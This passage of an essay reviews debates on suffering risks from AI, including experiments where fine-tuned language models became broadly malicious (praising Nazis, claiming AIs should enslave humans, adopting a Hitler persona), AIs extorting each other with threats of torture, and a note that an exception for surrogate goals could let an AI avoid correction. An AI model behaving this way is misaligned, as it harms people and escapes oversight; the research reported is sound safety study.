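−0.10 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × m = 0.01m − 0.001,

and the work does harm as soon as m exceeds 0.1. Replacing misaligned AI with aligned AI no longer reduces suffering, so nothing offsets a near miss that is even slightly worse.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked why any particular piece of AI safety work should reduce s-risks more than it increases them. The contributor was thinking of an AI that killed everyone and had no use for consciousness, which might leave a universe without suffering. Safety work makes that outcome less likely, so it might increase the risk of astronomical suffering.

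One commenter, who disclosed a conflict of interest, answered with a dartboard analogy. The bullseye is the future people want, other parts of the board include terrible futures, and missing the board scores zero, as when an AI fills the universe with paperclips. Better aim could be dangerous if developers would otherwise miss the board. But the commenter argued that everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend, and expected obvious techniques to be enough to hit the board even without safety researchers. In that case, better aim moves darts towards the bullseye.

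In the example, if alignment work instead moves 10 percentage points of probability from near misses to aligned AI, expected suffering changes by 0.01 − 0.1m, so the work helps whenever m exceeds 0.1. Bad near misses, which previously counted against alignment work, now count in its favour. Whether the extra research reduces or increases expected suffering therefore depends heavily on what AI developers would achieve without it. The commenter limited the dartboard claim to one type of AI design and allowed that other designs might produce random goals even after a reasonable effort to avoid them.

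The questioner was not persuaded, replying that an AI's goals can resemble human ones to varying degrees and that any step closer might raise the risk, because an AI that cares more about sentience may create more sentient beings. The commenter answered that safety research includes asking whether to try to give an AI human values at all, and may conclude that no one should. It also covers accidents, such as a sign error that turns "minimize suffering" into "maximize suffering". Someone who studies such errors in advance will probably do better than someone who doesn't, just as a team that reads the rules of a board game will probably beat one that throws them away.

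The questioner agreed that work on accidents was useful to know about, but doubted that the two kinds of research stay separate in practice, because techniques for learning human values may later help someone take the risk of trying to install those values in an AI. This is a good reason to judge projects one by one. A study of sign errors has a clear benefit and little obvious downside, while a better method for teaching an AI everything humans value could make either the best or the worst outcomes more likely.

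### Worst-case AI safety

In 2018, Gloor judged alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive when done with little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive when done with great concern for avoiding them. Worst-case AI safety is work of the second kind. It aims to prevent the worst failures rather than raise the chance of complete success. In the first example above, if m were 50, alignment work would add 0.409 units of suffering. If a safeguard kept near misses to an average of 5 units, the work would instead reduce suffering by 0.041 units, even with no increase in the chance of full success.

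Gloor favoured systems that accept correction, because people would have more time to notice and fix flaws. He also liked approaches in which an AI acts on what a human overseer would approve after thinking for a very long time, rather than on quick feedback. Developers might first build an AI with limited impact that makes the world more stable and prevents an arms race, and leave harder decisions until later. Above all, he thought early AI designs should not try to specify human values in full, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had also argued. An AI without a detailed account of human values is less likely to end up pursuing a distorted version of them.

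Gloor considered AI policy especially promising because careful, cooperative development would be good on every moral view. He also expected people with different values to favour many of the same technical methods, at least while researchers did not feel short of time. They would differ mainly over when to stop. Once the worst failures were very unlikely, upside-focused people might turn to other problems, but downside-focused people would still find it extremely important to make those failures even less likely.

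### Is AI the right place to intervene?

In a companion essay, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Gloor argues that an AI smarter than humans would probably be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, so influencing those goals would be an unusually lasting way to influence the future. Magnus Vinding, who also wants to reduce as much suffering as possible, disputed this point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

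Vinding's main objection is that Gloor's argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Gloor defines it as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, but AI researchers mostly improve cognitive abilities. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power plants would produce no more energy. Vinding estimates that most machines and energy technologies already reach 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum possible efficiency, so their efficiency can double a couple of times at most. Computing power had also grown exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or declined slightly. Vinding therefore doubts that better software would lead to runaway growth, and expects machines to overtake humans gradually, one task at a time.

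Vinding also thinks the essay moves between a broad claim and a narrow one. The broad claim, that biological humans will not control most of the future, is plausible but amounts to little more than advice to influence the long-term future. The narrow claim is that the goals of a few AI systems may determine everything. Vinding asks for more research into what altruists should prioritize before they commit to AI.

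Some of the evidence is out of date. Vinding pointed out that DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero won only 28 of 100 chess games against an older version of Stockfish and drew the rest. He doubted that this kind of trial-and-error learning would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities. Single AI systems now handle a far wider range of intellectual work than those game-playing programs did. The argument about physical limits has held up better, but it is more about how quickly AI could transform the economy than about who would eventually control it.

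The disagreement about control matters more for choosing what to work on. If power stays spread across many AI systems, companies and governments, shaping the goals of any one system will achieve less, and rules and institutions will matter more. Gloor's list of dangers includes futures without a single dominant AI, and his support for AI policy makes sense on either view.

### Adding safeguards to alignment work

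By 2023, Gloor had become less willing to say whether alignment work reduces s-risks overall. In a post addressed to alignment researchers, he wrote that it makes some s-risks more likely and others less likely. He also found it unclear what to compare alignment work with, since AI companies would try to align their systems even if researchers motivated by effective altruism stopped. He now thought the question mattered less than it had seemed, because an indirect effect of uncertain direction is probably smaller than the effect of measures aimed directly at s-risks. In his view, people could therefore combine alignment work with enough targeted safeguards that the two together would reduce s-risks.

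This replaces a difficult estimate with a practical task, but it works only if effective safeguards exist. Gloor's suggestions included keeping an AI's goals well away from any goal that a small error could turn into something worse than extinction. They also included training early systems not to reason about distant superintelligences, not building powerful AIs that have little to lose by bargaining recklessly, and preventing malevolent or antisocial motives from developing.

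Some of these measures could help even if alignment failed, because people might still influence what kind of misaligned AI emerged. Gloor thought alignment researchers were better placed to do this than s-risk specialists, who often knew less about AI systems. He acknowledged that it might be too early to design specific safeguards.

### Experiments on malicious personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk now does experiments on malevolent motives in language models. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a persona as a collection of tendencies that go together. The Center is especially concerned about sadism and spite, because an AI with these traits might create suffering deliberately. If an AI has to be misaligned, the Center would rather it were indifferent than malicious. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center decided in mid-2026 to concentrate on malevolent personas.

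This line of work grew out of a discovery about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give dangerous advice and assert that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On selected questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

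Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that both the content of the training examples and the intention they suggest matter. Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In another experiment listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time after training on statements of unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture.

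Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, suggest that models pick up bundles of traits from human writing, and that training that draws out one trait can bring out the rest. If they are right, faulty training may produce something recognisably human and cruel rather than something with a random goal. This partly supports the commenter who expected failures to land on the dartboard, and it makes the bad parts of the board more worrying.

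One way to prevent emergent misalignment is inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan and colleagues developed in work led by the Center. During training, researchers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and they remove the instruction when the model is in use. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found it effective against misalignment that arises when models learn to cheat on tasks.

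Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that the unwanted trait can remain after inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers matching Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model did so rarely or never. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. The model also often called itself Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, so the weakness varies from case to case.

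Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Restoring that prompt after training produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The second arrangement is closer to how companies train their models, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

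Later work suggests both an explanation and a partial remedy. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to its state during inoculation. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) inoculated only part of the training data and used a variety of ordinary prompts when training on examples known to be safe. The unwanted trait then appeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data. This worked even when only 5 per cent of the examples were known to be safe, provided the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

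These experiments show that ordinary-looking training can make a language model's behaviour broadly malicious, and that standard tests can miss this. We learn much less from them about astronomical suffering. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, while the s-risks that concern the Center involve a powerful AI with a lasting goal of causing harm. The experiments also don't bear on Gloor's indifferent AI, which could cause vast suffering without malice.

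Future AIs also may not have personas of this kind. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes the approach as "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. In its account of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic uses personas to explain how its models behave, but is unsure whether this will remain a good explanation as companies train models more intensively after the initial stage of learning from text.

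Testing models for spite would address the Center's concern more directly. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center described unpublished experiments on whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It was also studying how its own interventions might backfire, since a method for steering a model away from malice could have unintended effects.

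## Choosing a portfolio: cooperation with other values and bargaining between AI systems

Someone who accepts Gloor's judgements about extinction and AI may still doubt that downside-focused values are right. Many people who have thought hard about population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new lives, remain uncertain. Gloor advises them to estimate how valuable further reflection would be and how long it would take. They can then compare this with the good they could do now by acting on the views they find plausible.

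Gloor doesn't think reflection can settle everything. He imagines placing copies of his brain state in virtual worlds, where they would talk to the best philosophers, question superintelligent oracles and try out different moral intuitions. Even then, he would have to decide in advance which convictions the copies may revise and what to do if they disagree. He expects careful people to end up with one of several consistent views, so at some point a person may reasonably stop reflecting and act.

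For people who are completely undecided, Gloor recommends mostly work that both kinds of view endorse. His main candidates are AI strategy, AI safety that takes care to avoid the worst failures, and healthy communities around both. He also mentions international cooperation, concern for non-human minds and better decision-making in institutions. The portfolio can still include work that is bad by one view if its benefits by the other view are much larger. Preventing extinction could therefore be a high priority for someone who leans towards upside-focused views, knows of exceptionally good opportunities, or puts a lot of weight on option value.

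### The moral parliament

Gloor suggests imagining a moral parliament to weigh one view's gain against another's loss. Each moral view has delegates in proportion to the probability one gives it, and the delegates bargain and vote. A view's delegates, even if few, can win on the issues that matter most to that view by giving way on others.

The main alternative is to add up expected value across views, which lets the view with more at stake dominate. Suppose someone gives a downside-focused view 80 per cent probability and an upside-focused view 20 per cent, and can fund either pandemic prevention or worst-case AI safety. Pandemic prevention scores −1 on the downside-focused view and 1,000 on the upside-focused view, while AI safety scores 10 and 100. The expected score is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1,000 = 199.2 for pandemic prevention and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 for AI safety, so this person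 would fund pandemic prevention even though they think it is probably harmful.

Gloor also mentions variance voting, a method from William MacAskill's doctoral thesis that gives each view's scores the same spread before weighting them by probability. With only two projects, the better one under each view in effect scores 1 and the other −1. AI safety now scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and pandemic prevention −0.6. In a parliament, the downside-focused majority could outvote the minority and get the same result, or it could fund some pandemic prevention in return for votes on something else.

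Gloor gives some weight to expected value but more to the parliament, because he thinks comparing stakes predictably leaves downside-focused views with almost no influence. Whether it does depends on how the two views' scales are matched. If a unit of suffering counts equally on both views, the upside-focused view has more at stake, because it also counts all the happiness the future might contain. If a unit of happiness counts equally on both, a view that gives suffering 1,000 times as much weight could easily have more at stake. Neither view provides a basis for choosing between these scales, which seems a better reason to distrust the method than its bias against downside-focused views.

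### Cooperation between people with different values

People who are sure of their own values still have to live with others who don't share them. Gloor thinks they should give more weight to work that is good by other people's values and less to work that is bad by those values. How much to adjust depends on how many people hold those values and whether they are potential allies.

Part of Gloor's case for cooperation is common sense. In a comment under the essay, he describes two altruists who both think that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, while the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. They talk it over and still disagree. If altruists felt free to sabotage any work they considered harmful, these two would undermine each other despite having the same values.

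He also appeals to Kant and to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who both noticed that a choice can look different when treated as a policy for everyone in a similar position. Some theories of rational choice have a similar implication. Suppose two groups would each gain by undermining the other, whatever the other did, but would both lose if both did it. Under causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, each group should undermine the other. Under several rival theories, each should hold back if the groups reason alike, because each can then expect the other to make the same choice.

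But the groups may not reason alike. A 2024 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page argues that agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. The post is about cooperation with beings in distant parts of the universe, a topic Gloor mentions only in a footnote. If the post is right, this kind of decision theory gives less support to cooperation between groups with different values, and the case for it depends more on trust and reputation.

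Gloor concludes that downside-focused people should not make extinction more likely or sabotage those who work to prevent it. In the flawed paradise described earlier, nearly everyone would welcome relief for the miserable 1 per cent, but only people with strongly downside-focused values would welcome preventing the whole future. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so people oppose it for their own and their families' sake as well as for the sake of the distant future.

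The other rule applies to people who work to prevent extinction. Gloor thinks downside-focused views are plausible and common enough that these people should offset some of the harm their work may do according to those views. They could support targeted work on s-risks, for instance in AI safety.

### When one side is much larger

Gloor acknowledged in 2018 that most effective altruists seemed to hold upside-focused views. A large group has less to gain from a small group's goodwill, so the compromise might not last. The scores below are invented and show what one person's work is worth under each set of values.

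| Work | Upside-focused score | Downside-focused score |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 10 | −1 |
| Targeted work on s-risks | 1 | 10 |
| Work both sides endorse | 8 | 8 |

Suppose 90 people are upside-focused and 10 are downside-focused. If they all do the work they value most, the total value of their work is 910 by upside-focused values and 10 by downside-focused values. If the 10 downside-focused people and 20 of the upside-focused people switch to work that both sides endorse, the totals rise to 940 and 170, so everyone has a reason to agree.

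With 99 people on one side and 1 on the other, a deal is still possible but achieves less. The majority gains 7 when the one downside-focused person switches and loses 2 for each of its own members who switches, so it will agree to move at most three people. By downside-focused values, the total improves from −89 to −64, which is still worse than if nobody had done anything.

Self-interested trade can therefore work at any ratio, but a very small minority can't gain enough through it to cancel the harm. Cancelling it would require members of the majority to give downside-focused views some probability themselves, or to accept a norm that doesn't depend on bargaining strength.

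Gloor suggests a norm under which everyone would favour work that is good by all the commonly held views, weighting each view by the probability that people would adopt it after long reflection. Individuals would not have to spend time working through the philosophy, and nobody would have a reason to seek benefits for one view at the expense of another. But people would need a fairly accurate idea of which views reflection leads to. Gloor's impression is that more people come to hold upside-focused or strongly extinction-averse values after considering the arguments, so the norm might also leave downside-focused views with a modest share.

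### Improving the future if humanity survives

Gloor expected the two sides to find common ground in improving futures where humanity survives. Interest in this topic has since grown. In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether extra effort should go towards reducing the chance of extinction or increasing the value of futures where humanity survives. Later that year, the research organisation Forethought published a series of essays on "better futures".

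One of these, *How to make the future better*, covers ways to steer civilization in a good direction and to keep options open by delaying events that might commit it to a single path. According to the essay, some of these ideas may conflict with reducing existential risk, while others complement it. In many cases, the most important next step is more research.

This partly confirms Gloor's prediction, but some improvements to the future matter to only one side, such as turning a mediocre future without much suffering into a magnificent one. Delaying irreversible decisions is more promising common ground, because Gloor worries about points of no return.

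### Conflict between AI systems

AI systems with different goals may also have to share the future. Gloor discussed this problem only briefly in the 2018 essay. Besides the general danger of conflict, he warned that an AI with human values might attract threats, because another AI could extort resources from it by threatening to do things humans find terrible. He thought research on bargaining and decision theory could help people build AIs that avoid such outcomes.

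Conflict between AIs became central to the institute's work with its 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The agenda aims to find technical and political ways to prevent such conflict, using ideas from fields such as game theory and international relations. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the agenda still influences its priorities. By 2024, the Center was mainly concerned about AIs that deliberately create suffering during a conflict.

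Powerful AIs might fight even when both would prefer a deal. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they are incompatible. Either could promise to back down in that case, but might not do so because the other could exploit the promise by demanding more.

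### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed the idea for people who let representatives play a game for them and can't put probabilities on how the representatives will play. In symbols, let p be the original strategies, f(p) the changed ones, and Uᵢ the payoff to party i. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if

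Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every party and every possible p, and at least one party does strictly better for some p.

Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same 100 units of resources and each demands 60. They can't both have 60, so they go to war. The war destroys 40 units, and each AI has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each can expect 30 on average. If they had agreed to simulate the war and honour the result, they would have destroyed nothing and each could have expected 50. Neither would have had to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair division.

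The AIs don't have to be equally strong. If one had a 70 per cent chance of winning, the simulation would raise its expected share from 42 to 70 and its rival's from 18 to 30. A lottery would work just as well if both AIs agreed on the odds. It may be better from a downside-focused point of view, since a detailed simulation of a war could contain suffering minds.

Surrogate goals work in a similar way, by redirecting threats. Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about them in 2017. Suppose an AI cares about human welfare, and a rival might threaten to torture people unless the AI hands over resources. The AI could design its successor to also care about preventing something harmless, such as the display of a certain meaningless pattern. The successor would be just as likely to give in to a threat to display the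 pattern as to a threat of torture.

If torture would take 10 units of the rival's resources and displaying the pattern would take 9, the rival would rather threaten to display the pattern. The threat is just as likely to work, and the rival loses less if it fails. The AI makes the same concessions as before, but a failed threat now leads to a meaningless pattern instead of torture.

### The temptation to demand more

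The main difficulty is that a party may become more aggressive once conflict is less harmful to it. Suppose the first AI can demand 50 units, which the second will accept, or 60, which the second will accept with probability q and otherwise fight over. If the war is real, demanding 60 is worth 60q + 30(1 − q), which is more than 50 only if q is above two thirds. If the war is simulated, demanding 60 is worth 60q + 50(1 − q), which is more than 50 whenever q is above zero, so the first AI has a reason to demand 60 even if the second will almost certainly refuse.

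The second AI may then do better to stay out of the arrangement, since joining would encourage the first to demand more. Both could also lose if the first AI demands 60 because it expects a simulated war, and the second turns out not to take part. A real war would then leave them with 30 each, when they could have had 50 each in peace.

One proposed remedy is participation independence, which means that a party makes the same demands whether or not the other takes part. The other party can then join without weakening its own bargaining position. But the first AI could satisfy this condition by demanding 60 in either case, even if it would have demanded only 50 had it known beforehand that the second would stay out. The prospect of a simulated war would still have raised its demand.

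Foreknowledge independence rules this out by requiring the party to make the demand it would have made with that knowledge. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider this stricter condition important, although the precise argument for it is unclear. The difference could affect how developers build AIs. For example, an AI that sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may demand too much if it knows it will never suffer from the redirected threats.

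### When would AIs choose this for themselves?

An arrangement can be good for everyone and still fail because nobody wants to be the one to adopt it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, prove that under certain conditions each party would choose such an arrangement. In their model, each party submits a computer program that can read the other's program and respond to it. The parties choose their programs independently and know all the possible payoffs. Each picks the best program given its beliefs about what the other will submit, though those beliefs may be wrong.

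A party can build a renegotiation program around its original strategy. The program follows that strategy if the other party's program doesn't renegotiate. If both programs renegotiate, they work out what the original strategies would lead to and replace a wasteful outcome with a better one if they agree on it. A party that is certain the other won't punish it for renegotiating loses nothing by using such a program and may gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that such a party will renegotiate even when it expects exactly the same payoff either way.

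The parties might still insist on different replacements, which would recreate the original problem. To avoid this, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on what the other program is like, and the two choose from any overlap. Under further assumptions about beliefs, each party will include enough outcomes to guarantee both a minimum payoff. This minimum is what a party would get from its least favourite efficient outcome, an efficient outcome being one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A party can safely offer this much because the other party could get at least as much by conceding completely, so the offer gives the other party no reason to bargain harder.

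In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. One time slot is worth 3 to the first party and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants fail to agree, both parties get 0. Under the guarantee, each party gets at least 1.

The guarantee is much weaker in the dispute over 100 units. If the units can be divided in any way, the efficient divisions include those that give one AI everything, so each AI's guaranteed minimum is 0. A real war already gives each an expected 30, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. The guarantee matters when conflict would be worse for both sides than surrender, as in mutually assured destruction, an example Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they will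 avoid annihilation.

Downside-focused people worry most about such extreme conflicts, so a low minimum could still be valuable. But the payoffs reflect only the AIs' preferences. According to other research from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a conflict may be bad by human standards without being bad for the AIs. If neither AI cares about the minds that suffer in a war, the theorem doesn't guarantee those minds any protection.

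DiGiovanni also lists assumptions in the proof that need more work. One is that the parties commit independently. Unpublished work suggests the core argument may not need this, but an AI that commits first might influence what the other does. Another assumption is that parties can verify how a program would have responded to different opponents. If they can't, an AI might fear that its offer had made the other more aggressive. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem if it is enough to check that an AI's goals have changed.

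The assumption that nobody punishes cooperation can also be questioned, because an AI might ignore the details of another's program and bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements. The program used in the proof also offers its fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by negotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't confirmed this formally.

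### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but worries that humans or early AIs may rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans. The exception looks harmless in that case, but developers would have to make sure an AI couldn't use it as an excuse to avoid correction.

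The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) planned to turn its proposals into concrete requests to AI companies. At a workshop in February 2026, outside experts stressed the need to clear up conceptual confusions and to test models for behaviour that is unambiguously bad. The April agenda reflects this advice. It includes an argument to present to AI companies for keeping the option open where this takes few resources, but no request for resource-intensive changes to training.

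The tests check whether models recommend rash, irreversible commitments or fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable. They also check whether models understand the idea and can identify which questions about it remain unsettled. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni gives further guidance on what should count as a clear failure.

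The evidence so far is slight. In April, DiGiovanni gave an anecdotal impression that current models were "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, though they helped with some tasks. The Center has since posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out these improvements. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how well findings about today's models will apply to future ones.

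The Center on Long-Term Risk said in mid-2026 that its "very limited capacity" was holding back this work. It planned to hire researchers and organised a four-week online course for August, partly to find suitable candidates.
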